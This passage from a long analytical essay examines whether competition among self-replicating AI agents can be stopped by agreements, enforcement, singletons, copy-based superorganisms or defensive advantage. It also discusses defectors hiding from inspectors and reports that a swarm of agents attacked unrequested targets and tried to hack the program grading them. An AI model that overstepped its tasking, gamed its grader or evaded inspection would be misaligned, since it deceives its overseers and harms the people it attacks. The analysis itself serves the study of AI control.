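Even a tiny defector can take over if nobody stops it. In an example with invented figures, an expander breaks away with a millionth of all resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. After t years, the ratio of its resources to theirs is

ratio = 0.000001 × e^(0.01t)

The ratio reaches 1 after about 1,380 years, when the defector holds half of everything. The defector holds less than 1% for the first 920 years and more than 99% after about 1,840 years. Starting with ten times as much would shorten the time to reach half by only 230 years, so the gap in growth rates matters far more than the starting share. With a gap of ten percentage points, the defector would hold half after 138 years. If it doubled every month while the others didn't grow, it would reach half in about 20 months.

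Members with foresight can predict a defector's growth and act while it is still small and easy to stop. They may have to do so often. Suppose an agreement has 100 members, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking away in any year. The chance that all of them keep the agreement for t years is 0.999^(100t), which falls below one half after about seven years. For a 99% chance of a century without a breach, each member's yearly risk would have to be about one in a million.

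*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a settled galaxy, where many independent actors might each be able to build self-replicating machines or something worse. Even if the chance of this is small at any given time, it will almost certainly happen eventually unless a very widespread system of governance prevents it.

The calculation for the 100 members assumes that they break away independently. If they were all copies of one model, they would probably share any flaw. Breaches might then be rarer, but when one happened there might be no loyal members left to respond. Agents of different designs would probably breach an agreement more often, but the agreement would have a better chance of surviving each breach.

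#### Why a breach need not be fatal

Members can survive repeated breaches if they remove defectors faster than defectors grow. Suppose a fraction m of the members' resources passes to new defectors each year, defectors grow at a rate s relative to members, and enforcers remove them at a rate k. Removal here means anything that takes resources out of a defector's hands, from shutting it down to persuading it to rejoin. While the defectors' share p is small, it changes each year by about

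m + sp − kp

It stops changing when the gains and losses balance, at

p ≈ m / (k − s)

If m = 0.0001, s = 0.01 and k = 0.05, again as an illustration, the defectors' share settles near 0.25% and gets halfway there in about 17 years. An animal survives in much the same way, by continually destroying its precancerous cells.

Defection is then a losing strategy. But selection on values stays suspended only if enforcers judge agents by their conduct. An agent that wants to expand but keeps to the agreement should lose nothing. If enforcers removed agents for wanting to expand, differences in values would again determine whose values spread.

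The result also depends on k staying above s. If k fell to 0.02, the defectors' share would settle near 1%. If k fell below s, their share would keep growing until it was large.

An average removal rate can be misleading too. Suppose enforcers catch 99 of every 100 defectors on schedule but can never detect the hundredth. The hidden defectors would still grow by 1% a year relative to the members and would hold half of everything after about 920 years. Enforcement would also make the remaining defectors better at hiding, because those that hide badly would leave no successors, just as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

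However, a defector that mimics a member has to restrain itself like one wherever inspectors can see it, so it gains nothing until it stops pretending or finds somewhere to grow unseen. Members can therefore concentrate on finding unlisted hardware and making sure that no member could win by suddenly breaking the agreement. They can also keep some detection methods secret, so that a defector doesn't know which tests to prepare for. These precautions work less well if a defector understands the inspection system better than the inspectors do.

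### Newcomers

Members can most easily deal with the newcomers they build themselves, because the agreement's terms can bind the makers. Suppose 100 members each hold 1% of resources, and every new agent is entitled to the same share as an existing member. One member could build ten successors with its own values, and agents with those values would then hold 10% of resources instead of 1%. The members can prevent this by taking each newcomer's share out of its maker's, so that the eleven agents split the original 1%.

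This rule requires knowing who made each agent. Three members might each contribute code to an agent that a fourth trains, and perhaps none of the four would want to give up resources for it. If someone outside the agreement builds an agent, the terms don't bind its maker.

The members could offer such an agent a place. It has a reason to accept if its share would be larger than what it could expect to win outside. A weak newcomer will accept a smaller share, so early detection helps, as it does with defectors. But if the members offer every newcomer a generous share, outsiders will build agents just to collect it, and if they offer too little, newcomers will stay outside. A newcomer that wants growth for its own sake may accept a place only until it is strong enough to leave.

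Some newcomers might come from other stars. Hanson quotes two arguments by astronomers that these newcomers would be peaceful, and in both, selection among civilisations favours restraint. Michael Papagiannis thought that only civilisations that had replaced material expansion with other goals would survive the limits of growth. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their weapons, leaving the least aggressive to settle the galaxy.

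Hanson thinks such arguments use intuition in place of social theory. They are also fragile, because one civilisation that survived its weapons and kept growing could settle everything the others left empty. Sagan and Newman themselves required peacefulness to extend, "with very high precision", to every state and individual in a civilisation.

Space could look empty even if colonists had raced through it. In Hanson's model, a region that colonists passed through long ago may contain vast unused resources and lone inhabited systems like ours. Few colonists stay far behind the frontier, and any stragglers hurry to catch up. But he expects some traces, such as debris, ships' exhaust and a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth.

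Members of an agreement can't include a civilisation they don't know about, but with foresight they can prepare to meet one. They only have to grow at the same rate as one another, so they can keep expanding and become much stronger than if they had agreed not to grow. They would still be at a disadvantage against a civilisation that put all its resources into expansion.

### Drift

A drifting member is harder to recognise than a defector because it may not know that it has changed. Suppose each agent checks that its successor differs from it by no more than 1% of the range of values the original agent would tolerate. After 100 successors, the lineage could reach the far edge of that range even though every successor passed. Comparing each successor with the original agent instead of its parent would catch this kind of drift.

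But the original agent is a poor judge of situations it never imagined. Suppose the agreement limits computing power, and a member's distant successor develops a machine that does the same work by a process nobody had thought of when the members signed. The successor may sincerely believe that the machine isn't a computer. It would answer every question in the original test as its ancestor did, so the disagreement would appear only when it built the machine.

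Drift alone doesn't restore selection, since the two are separate terms in Price's equation. If every member still leaves the same number of successors, a taste for music can turn into a taste for chess without selection favoring either one. Drift endangers the agreement when it changes the members' commitment to it. They could protect that commitment much more strictly than their other values, which would take less effort than freezing all their values and leave them free to learn.

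Agents that learn from the same data, or from one another, could also drift in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the change. They might eventually vote to end the agreement under its own rules, and enforcers would have no cheaters to remove. The founders could guard against this by storing copies of themselves with the power to veto such a vote, but those copies could also block a sensible correction.

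Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the first immortal beings, lasting self-modification, and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence among the developments that could make early choices persist for an extremely long time. It doesn't express much confidence that any of these will happen. An agent that can modify itself can lock in its values, including any that have already drifted.

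### Who pays for enforcement

Removing a defector benefits every member, including those that didn't help. In another invented example, each of 100 members can contribute 1 unit towards enforcement. Each contribution produces benefits worth 20 units, which all the members share equally, so the contributor gets back only 0.2. If everyone contributes, each member ends up with 20 − 1 = 19. If only one member refuses, it ends up with 19.8. If they all refuse for that reason, each ends up with 0.

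Social scientists call an agent that keeps a rule but leaves others to enforce it a second-order free rider, to distinguish it from a first-order free rider, which breaks the rule itself. Leaving enforcement to others is more tempting when a defector grows slowly, because waiting one more year adds only about 1% to the effort eventually needed to remove it.

One answer is to punish members that don't enforce the agreement. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a "metanorm". In his simulations, a norm against cheating usually collapsed without a metanorm and held with one. José Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005 and could get the opposite result by running it for longer or slightly changing its settings. A metanorm also raises the question of who will punish members that don't apply it.

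The chain of punishers need not go on forever, since each step takes less effort than the one before. If defection is rare, members rarely have to punish defectors, and they have to punish lax enforcers even more rarely. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2001 that at some step a member gains so little by shirking that a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs the gain. Humans have that tendency, but AI agents might not unless their makers gave it to them.

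Members could instead pay into a common fund that hires inspectors. They would pay before any breach occurred, so free riders would be visible even when no one had broken the agreement. Karl Sigmund and colleagues found in a 2010 model that such funds could replace punishment by individuals, provided they also punished those who hadn't paid in. Such a fund seems the best fit for AI agents, because a contract could collect the payments automatically.

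A large member might voluntarily spend resources on enforcement, as the economist Mancur Olson pointed out about groups in general. If the members in the example shared benefits in proportion to their resources, one with 10% of the resources would get back 2 units for each unit it spent. Any member with more than 5% would gain by doing this. The agreement would then depend on its most powerful members, which are also best placed to break it.

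Letting enforcers keep what they confiscate would solve the free-rider problem, but members would then compete to hunt defectors, and the keenest hunters would grow fastest. The values that made them keen would spread, and so would a habit of accusing members who hadn't defected. A fixed wage that enforcers couldn't spend on copying themselves would avoid this.

Enforcers' values can drift too. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishing both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them can keep almost any rule in place, including one that harms everyone. Enforcers whose values had changed could use the same system to impose a new rule. Dividing enforcement among several inspectors helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent inspectors each have a 1% chance of going wrong in a given century, the chance that all three do is one in a million, but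 if they are copies of one model, it may be close to 1%.

### Competition inside a large agent

Agents that merge into one don't necessarily escape selection, because selection can act on the merged agent's parts. A large agent would probably have to divide computing power among many processes running at once. If it gives more to the processes that report the best results and copies their methods elsewhere, processes that exaggerate their results will grow, as will those that make the rest of the system depend on them. Price's equation applies too, with v as a process's tendency to exaggerate and w as the computing power it gets in the next round.

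Selection among an agent's parts could undo a merger of goals. If A and B build a successor that pursues both their aims, some of its parts may specialise in A's and others in B's. If the parts that serve A happen to be better at winning computing power, A's aims will gradually dominate, even though the formula for combining the two goals never changes.

Hanson (2008) observes that coordination in biology has always been local. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but they compete on larger scales. An AI agent can extend coordination in some ways that a body cannot. It can restore a misbehaving part from a backup, compare a part's reports with its records, or copy a useful method without giving more power to the process that discovered it. It can also assign computing power by need, or by lottery where needs are equal.

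These controls have drawbacks. An agent can discover which methods work by letting its parts compete, so one that suppressed all internal competition might learn more slowly. Central control also becomes harder as an agent grows. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, so a planet-sized agent could still consult its parts many times a second. If an agent's hardware surrounded the Sun at the Earth's distance, a signal would take almost 17 minutes to cross it. The parts would have to make most decisions themselves, which would give them more room to pursue their own aims.

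### Settlers light-years away

Enforcement across interstellar distances would be slow even with perfect inspectors. If a colony ten light-years away breaks the agreement, the other members can't find out for ten years, and any force they send needs at least ten more to arrive. A colony that doubled its resources every year could be a million times larger by then.

The earlier removal formula assumed that enforcers might catch a defector at any moment. With distant colonies there is a minimum delay. If a fraction m of resources breaks away each year, grows at a relative rate s, and is out of reach for D years before enforcers remove it, then the ratio of breakaway resources to loyal ones settles near

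m(e^(sD) − 1) / s

The following figures again use m = 0.0001 and s = 0.01. They assume that enforcers act immediately, travel at almost the speed of light and always win.

| Distance to the colonies | Shortest delay | Breakaway resources for every 100 units still loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 0.2 |
| 50 light-years | 100 years | 1.7 |
| 150 light-years | 300 years | 19 |
| 250 light-years | 500 years | 147 |

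Real colonies would run short of local resources and have to spread to keep growing, so the last rows may be too pessimistic. The assumption that enforcers always win is very optimistic, especially against a colony that has had 500 years to prepare.

However, selection would act most strongly on spreading. In Hanson's race for the stars, whoever spreads fastest takes the frontier, and a colony that used any resources to obey distant rules would have fewer left for speed.

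Besides the lack of property rights, Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change and that colonies are free to act on them. An agreement could try to make either assumption false. Members could send out only colonists whose values they had carefully checked, or put an inspector on every ship. The inspector would notice a breach at once and might be able to stop it alone. But it would have to resist drift for thousands of years among the colonists it was watching, with nobody nearby to check it.

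Members could also keep the number of generations low. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a claim by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send more probes to nearby stars. This would remove the long chain of colonies between galaxies but leave a shorter one within each galaxy. *Space races* draws on the same plan but notes that the plan was not designed for speed and that competition inside a civilisation might lead to different choices.

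Distance could protect loyal members from defectors, just as it protects defectors from enforcers. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who thinks giant energy weapons might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, but that longer distances would prevent such rapid attacks. The essay replies that a slow attack may be just as destructive if it eventually arrives. A defector could also send software instead of a weapon. The software would travel at the speed of light, and if a loyal system ran it, the defector could gain a copy of itself inside that system.

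In Nautilus, Émile Torres used evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

The members would have the best chance of binding settlers before any left. Hanson's model gives some reason to think there would be time to do this, because in two of the cases he analysed, colonists do better to wait until growth at home has slowed. He infers that colonists with the preferences selection favours would stay in the solar system until economic growth stopped accelerating. Until then, every possible member could reach the others by radio within a few hours. A single impatient group could still leave early, and each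 year the others spent negotiating would add to its lead.

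## Three arrangements that could keep selection suspended

A restraint agreement has to hold for as long as anyone could gain by breaking it, which may be forever. Assadi finds it hard to see what could stop competition from deciding the future other than a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. A world government could ban practices that give their users an edge. Under strong multilateral coordination, separate powers would restrain one another. A strong defensive advantage would make resources much easier to hold than to seize, so a group could ignore its more competitive rivals.

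Any of these arrangements would make a chosen future possible without guaranteeing it, since a world government might let competition continue. A chosen future could also contain plenty of selection. Assadi does not object to firms competing for customers, as long as someone set up the competition on purpose. A world government that bred its citizens for kindness would be choosing the future by redirecting selection rather than suspending it.

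### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a population in which some agents, which he calls "eudaemonic", spend part of their resources on humour, art, friendship and other things they enjoy for their own sake. Others put everything into productivity and spread faster. The eudaemonic agents can try to prevent the faster kind from arising, or they can change the conditions that help it spread.

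Prevention doesn't work by itself. Error-correcting codes can stop copying mistakes, but agents also change as they learn, add new abilities or borrow parts of one another's minds, and nobody can predict every combination. Stopping all of this would require a society in which nothing changed. Even then, the population would probably include fast spreaders from the start. Bostrom is sure that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they were software, and would gladly give up leisure to make more.

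The remaining arrangement is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing the agents that spread fastest and subsidising the rest. Bostrom doubts that a free market would achieve this. The more productive agents might rob the others or get laws passed in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents might also gradually become non-eudaemonic, with too few changing back. And agents that all want art and friendship to exist in the distant future might each rely on the others to bring that about, which is the same free-rider problem that enforcement has.

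A single state could impose the tax, but it would then produce less than its neighbours. Selection would act among states instead of among its citizens. Foresight makes this worse, because rulers who expect to fall behind may drop the policy long before any rival threatens them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no rivals and so selection cannot act at a higher level.

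A singleton needs the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI. Such an AI could stay almost invisible in daily life. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

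Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international bodies. Assadi notes the same trend but replies that no state has ever ruled the world. He describes how one might. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country that starts at 15% to something like 95%. But several countries might accelerate together. And even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time left to life on Earth.

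Distance is a problem for a singleton too. Bostrom suggests that it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law requiring them to pass on that desire. As technology improved, the law would require stricter checks, so that each colony's chance of defecting fell towards zero. That chance would have to fall faster than the number of colonies grew. Suppose the number of new colonies doubles every generation and the first has a 1% chance of defecting. If the risk per colony halves each generation, there is roughly a 26% chance of at least one defection over 30 generations, or about a billion colonies. If the risk falls by three-quarters each generation, the chance of any defection stays below 2% however long expansion continues.

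### Groups of copies that act as one

An agent that can copy itself may be able to form a government from its copies instead of from strangers. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers brain emulations, computer programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

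Such a group could prevent value drift as follows:

1. It saves one emulation and tests its loyalties exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of its software.
2. It runs as many copies as it needs, all of which start with the same motives.
3. After a short period of work it deletes each copy and replaces it with a fresh one from the saved state.

No copy lives long enough to change its mind. Shulman thinks billions of them could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, perhaps with one officer for every other resident. The copies would have to accept deletion. He suggests that some people might accept it if they regarded it as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before.

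Competition would favour such groups once copying had pushed wages down to the cost of hardware. A superorganism can save a worker at its most rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times, letting the group outbid emulations that want to keep living. In an unregulated market, selection could therefore produce the groups best equipped to suspend it.

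Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose only copies, which it could replace once it had rebuilt its hardware.

Rival superorganisms could still make treaties and enforce them with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. A team would work inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering, and each member would have its own way to raise the alarm. The team could send only short, public messages. The parties would regularly reset it to its saved state, so a country could let inspectors in without worrying that they would carry its secrets home. Shulman thinks that enough superorganisms linked in this way would amount to a singleton.

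Resetting a copy also erases what it has learned. A police force reset to the same saved state for a century would know nothing about crimes invented after that state was saved, so somebody would have to update it from time to time. With daily resets and an update every ten years, the officers' values could drift on ten occasions in a century instead of continuously. That is a great improvement, but a mistake in any update would affect every officer at once.

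### Merged minds

Millidge imagines minds going further and joining into one, much as single cells joined to form animals. A merged mind that grew by attracting members would need values with wide appeal, since agents that don't care about paperclips have no reason to join a mind devoted to making them. He thinks such a mind might keep growing until it became a singleton. It might instead behave like a slime mould, whose cells come together to reproduce and then separate. The minds could then resume competing each time they separated.

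Signal delay limits how large a merged mind can be and still think as one. Light takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, so a mind that wanted to settle there would have to send a successor and trust it. Millidge expects that how far any coherent set of values can spread will depend on how well a mind can align its successors. A mind that expected a successor's values to diverge from its own might decide not to launch it.

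Suppose a distant colony's values would take 1,000 years without contact to drift beyond what the parent mind could accept. The colony's report and the parent's correction each have to cross the distance between them, so the parent could correct colonies in time only if they were within about 500 light-years. A mind that expanded no farther would keep its values intact, but it would leave the rest of our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years across, to anyone who cared less about drift.

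### Whether AI-run institutions could keep their goals

A singleton could also be an institution run by AIs that follow fixed instructions. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. They also argue that institutions run by AGI could, with high probability, pursue such values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

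Assadi draws on their work to explain why AGI might succeed where human institutions have failed. People have mostly passed on their values in writing, which leaves a lot out, and when they die, successors who disagree with them take over. An AGI system needn't age. It can store a much fuller record of what its founders wanted and move that record out of danger. If its goals drift, someone may be able to restore an earlier version.

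Storing the record is the easy part. Suppose it takes a quadrillion bits (about 125 terabytes), each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and the AIs compare all their copies annually and correct any that disagree with the majority. Over a trillion years, they should expect about three quadrillion errors with three copies, but with eleven copies that fail independently, the chance of even one error is below one in a million.

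Somebody still has to interpret a perfect record. Finnveden and colleagues treat interpreting goals as a separate problem from making AI systems follow that interpretation and from verifying their loyalty. As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests that an agent that wants to change itself could first make a copy of itself and give the copy authority to undo the change within a set period. This protects against changes the copy can recognise as bad, but it would do less against gradual drift.

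A world government could become less competent even if its goals did not change. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to rot with age, and a world government would have no competitor to show it how badly it was doing.

The institution must also defeat everyone who wants to replace it. According to *What is lock-in*, the physicist Riedel defines lock-in as an AGI singleton whose values don't change. On that definition, lock-in is a way to make an existing singleton last, but it doesn't help anyone create one. Technical feasibility also doesn't make it likely that the people who build such an institution would get it right.

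### Separate powers that restrain one another

Assadi distinguishes a world government from strong multilateral coordination by adapting the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence. A world government would have that monopoly everywhere, whereas powers that merely coordinate would keep their own forces. The boundary is blurred, and he isn't sure, for example, whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when it was only a loose confederation.

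Bostrom defines a singleton differently and counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one. By his definition, a multilateral order strong enough to control evolution permanently would also be a singleton. He and Assadi therefore disagree less than they seem to about what is needed.

The main practical difference between a multilateral order and a singleton is whether a member can leave. In a multilateral order, members keep their own forces, so each stays only while that is better for it than leaving. A new weapon or a jump in one member's growth can make leaving the better option, so the others would have to keep the terms attractive for as long as the order lasted. In a singleton, a member could not leave even if it came to hate the arrangement. A multilateral order is therefore more likely to end because a strong member leaves, and a singleton because somebody takes control of it from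 within.

Assadi gives the internet as an example of coordination without force. Thousands of separate networks exchange routing information through a shared protocol, though no central authority could force them to. But a network that abandoned the protocol would cut itself off from the others. Agents, by contrast, could expect to grow faster after leaving a restraint agreement, so its members would have to make leaving worse than staying.

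One arrangement is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Bostrom points out that once enough agents follow such a code, and can tell who else does, the rest may join out of self-interest. Suppose followers trade only with followers and everyone else trades only with one another. If following the code costs 10% of what an agent would earn by trading with everybody, agents earn more by joining once more than 55% have joined. Below that level they earn more by staying out, so the founders would need a majority before self-interest led others to join. If the code became universal and strong enough to coordinate the whole of society, Bostrom would again call it a singleton.

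Coordination would be much easier if agents came to want the same things. Assadi considers three reasons they might:

- People's political disagreements may be mostly about facts, which better research could settle.
- There may be moral truths that inquiry can discover, as it discovers truths about physics.
- Even without such truths, people who think carefully enough about their own values may end up in much the same place.

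He doesn't claim that any of these will happen. If values converged completely, selection would have no variation to act on, but a few growth-maximising agents would be enough to restart it.

Greater wealth might also reduce conflict, because a rich person gains little from another dollar and has a lot to lose in a fight. Assadi warns that this is a fact about present human psychology and may not last. An AI agent that valued its millionth star system as much as its first would have as much reason to fight after growing rich as it had before.

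### Cheap defence

A strong enough defensive advantage removes the need to agree with anyone. Suppose an attacker has to spend R times as much as a defender does, and both lose whatever they spend. The defender must then put a fraction

1 / (R + 1)

of its holdings into defence before an attack costs more than it could gain. If R is 10, this is about 9%, and if R is 100, about 1%. The size of the rival doesn't come into it, so a small community of music lovers could live as it liked beside a far larger neighbour. A neighbour that hated music might still attack at a loss. If R is 1, the music lovers would have to spend half of everything they had on defence.

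Assadi finds a possible precedent in the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers across the major continents but could not reach the most remote islands, and some Andamanese still live as foragers. Their protection weakened when other people built better ships. An advantage that lasted thousands of years and then vanished would only postpone competition.

If holdings are easy to defend, agents can keep what they have, but rivals can still take whatever is unclaimed. Bostrom points out that eudaemonic agents could survive in undiminished numbers yet end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth. He would regard that as a disaster, because the fast spreaders would have used up resources that could have served better purposes. Selection between territories would stop only when nothing was left to claim, and it could continue within each territory. Easy defence would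 also make an agreement less necessary but harder to enforce, because it would protect defectors too.

Some people expect defenders to win in space because attackers must move their forces across enormous distances, while whoever arrived first can build defences from local material. Assadi adds that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to attack one another. Each group could then have its own singleton.

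Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people often are that defence will have the advantage in space, though he doesn't claim expertise in the physics. One reason for doubt is that the most efficient structures, such as a vast array of collectors around a star, may be too large to dodge an incoming projectile. Another is that destroying a target may be much easier than capturing it. If defence required a lot of resources, peaceful agents would have to build large arsenals. Growth-maximising agents would be glad to join that arms race, so a treaty would be unlikely to end it.

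Assadi takes no position on which side technology will eventually favour. He adds that agents might need to give up a lot now to reach the point where defence takes few resources, as in the strategy of competing first and spending later.

### Whether the list is complete

Several apparent alternatives are examples of these three arrangements. Bostrom describes a general war in which agents bind themselves permanently to coalitions. Eudaemonic agents that happened to join the winning side would be safe afterwards, but the winning coalition would be a singleton. One lineage with frozen values could fill the world with identical copies, but only if it could keep everyone else out.

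Frequency-dependent selection is harder to classify. Millidge notes that when one kind of organism becomes very common, others evolve to exploit it and its advantage shrinks. This is one reason no single species of plankton has taken over the ocean. Something similar might stop growth-maximising agents from taking over completely, without a government, a treaty or defence that takes few resources. But selection would continue, and a set of values would survive only if its holders did well when they were rare.

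Competition might also happen to lead to a future that people would have chosen. Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or deny that competition's default course is bad. Such an outcome would avoid the future that Assadi fears, but only by luck and without suspending selection.

The list also leaves out knowledge. Assadi says humanity would have to understand the long-run effects of its actions far better than it does now in order to choose its future, and he leaves open whether it ever could. Without that understanding, even a perfectly secure world government could carefully steer towards a result that nobody wanted. He also sets aside aliens, although the problem would return whenever one civilisation met another.

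### The lower bound

If competition is bound to decide the future when all three arrangements are missing, the chance that it will do so is at least the chance that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier arrangements have failed:

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

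He gives no estimate of his own. The following figures are only illustrations.

| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21% | 21% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 4% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 12% |

Someone who thinks all three failures are equally likely must give each a chance of about 21% or less to get the bound below 1%. Being 96% sure of a world government and 50% sure of each of the other two arrangements brings it down to 1%. Assadi wants to show that nobody can dismiss an unchosen future without being very confident about at least some of these arrangements.

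The absence of a world government affects the second and third probabilities. If one failed to form because the leading powers could not trust one another, the same mistrust would probably spoil multilateral coordination too, which raises the second probability. But cheap defence makes conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is also some evidence that defence is cheap, which lowers the third.

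The calculation also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. Assadi adjusts for this by multiplying the result by the chance of avoiding both, so an 80% chance would lower 12.5% to 10%. The bound may need a larger correction upward, because it counts only futures in which all three arrangements are missing. If competition had a 20% chance of deciding the future even when one or more of the arrangements came about, the 12.5% in the first row would rise to 30%.

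## Selection that happens before AI agents can agree

An agreement that suspends selection preserves whatever values its members have when they sign it. If competition has already changed their values, the agreement preserves the changed ones. The argument's fifth premise, that agents still have values worth keeping when they agree, therefore depends on how much selection happens before they agree.

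### The timing argument

Agents far more capable than humans could probably find a way to stop a race that all of them disliked. But AI systems might build other AI systems for a long time before any of them could make a binding agreement. Those systems would differ in how much they cared about humans, how carefully they designed successors and how good they were at getting resources. The agents that eventually negotiated would mostly be descendants of the systems that outgrew the rest. They would bargain for their own values rather than any that had died out by then.

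Suppose half of the first generation cares about humans and the other half cares only about growth. Caring uses up some resources, so the agents that care leave slightly fewer successors. After some number of generations, both kinds sign an agreement that fixes their shares of all resources permanently. With these invented figures, the caring agents would keep the following shares:

| Generations before the agreement | Caring agents leave 1% fewer successors | Caring agents leave 5% fewer successors |
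|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 37% |
| 50 | 38% | 7% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.6% |

In this example, the caring agents lose almost all of their share of the population before they sign the agreement, because they spend 100 generations at a 5% disadvantage. This happens even though nobody cheats and nobody loses anything under the agreement itself.

Competition could also change minds in ways they would not regret. Assadi imagines digital minds that are easy to copy and to modify for their jobs. They might concentrate better, enjoy their work more or be more afraid of doing it badly. They might also lose whatever their work didn't require, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they would lose conscious experience because it didn't help them compete. Such minds might run the world's economy and negotiate a flawless agreement, but they would have no obvious reason to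 ask for consciousness back.

Assadi's test for whether a future was chosen is whether the dominant actors would have wanted it before the competition began. By that test, an agreement among the survivors can come too late even if all of them are happy with it. Saved copies of earlier systems would help only if somebody wanted to restore them, and the agents deciding whether to do so would have the later values.

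### How values might survive until then

The competition may end after only a few generations. One AI system might gain such a lead that it had no rivals left, or agents might learn early to make binding agreements. With a 1% disadvantage per generation, the caring agents in the example have lost hardly anything after ten generations.

Patient agents could also keep their values through a longer contest by competing now and acting on those values later. But the first AI agents may be as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans often are, and selection would then act mainly on what they wanted. Patience protects only the values that still exist when patient agents appear, so the number of generations before then may matter most.

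Weak concerns might survive even among impatient agents, because acting on them takes so few resources. If an agent gave a millionth of its resources to human welfare and left a millionth fewer successors as a result, the share of agents like it would fall from 50% to 27% over a million generations. This assumes that a millionth is enough to protect humans. In an all-out race, agents might produce so much energy that the oceans boiled. Humans would then need enormous shelters, which an agent that cared about them only slightly would not provide. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the agents could agree to limit the damage before then.

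Selection might produce kindness in AI agents, as it probably did in humans. Training AI systems on human approval could have a similar effect, but that effect depends on humans continuing to decide which systems succeed.

### Who selects AI systems today

Humans currently do most of the selecting. Developers train and test versions of a model, release the ones they prefer and reuse the methods that worked. Customers influence how many copies run by choosing which models to pay for. A model's number of successors (w in Price's equation) depends largely on what these people want, so the parties able to restrain competition are mostly companies and states.

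Their choices depend largely on money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that this is true of any emerging technology, and that regulations matter because they reward some uses and punish others. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the AI industry police itself.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks competition can also improve behaviour, and calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practices drew them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

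If he is right, selection among companies can favour caution as long as recruits and customers reward it. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also worries that applicants may praise a practice just to get the job. Rivals would then copy the practices recruits said they liked, which might not be the ones that made systems safe.

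Human control over selection may already be weakening. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. It also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. If an agent can change its own grade, its developers may copy it for a success it never had, and so unintentionally select for agents that deceive them.

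### Companies that slow down alone

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rule like this leaves room for restraint when the company is well ahead, but not when the race is closest.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, reports that another Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too. Its writer had remarked in June that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would never slow down. An assurance contract that required every AI agent to sign would have the same weakness, since a single growth-maximising agent could block it by refusing.

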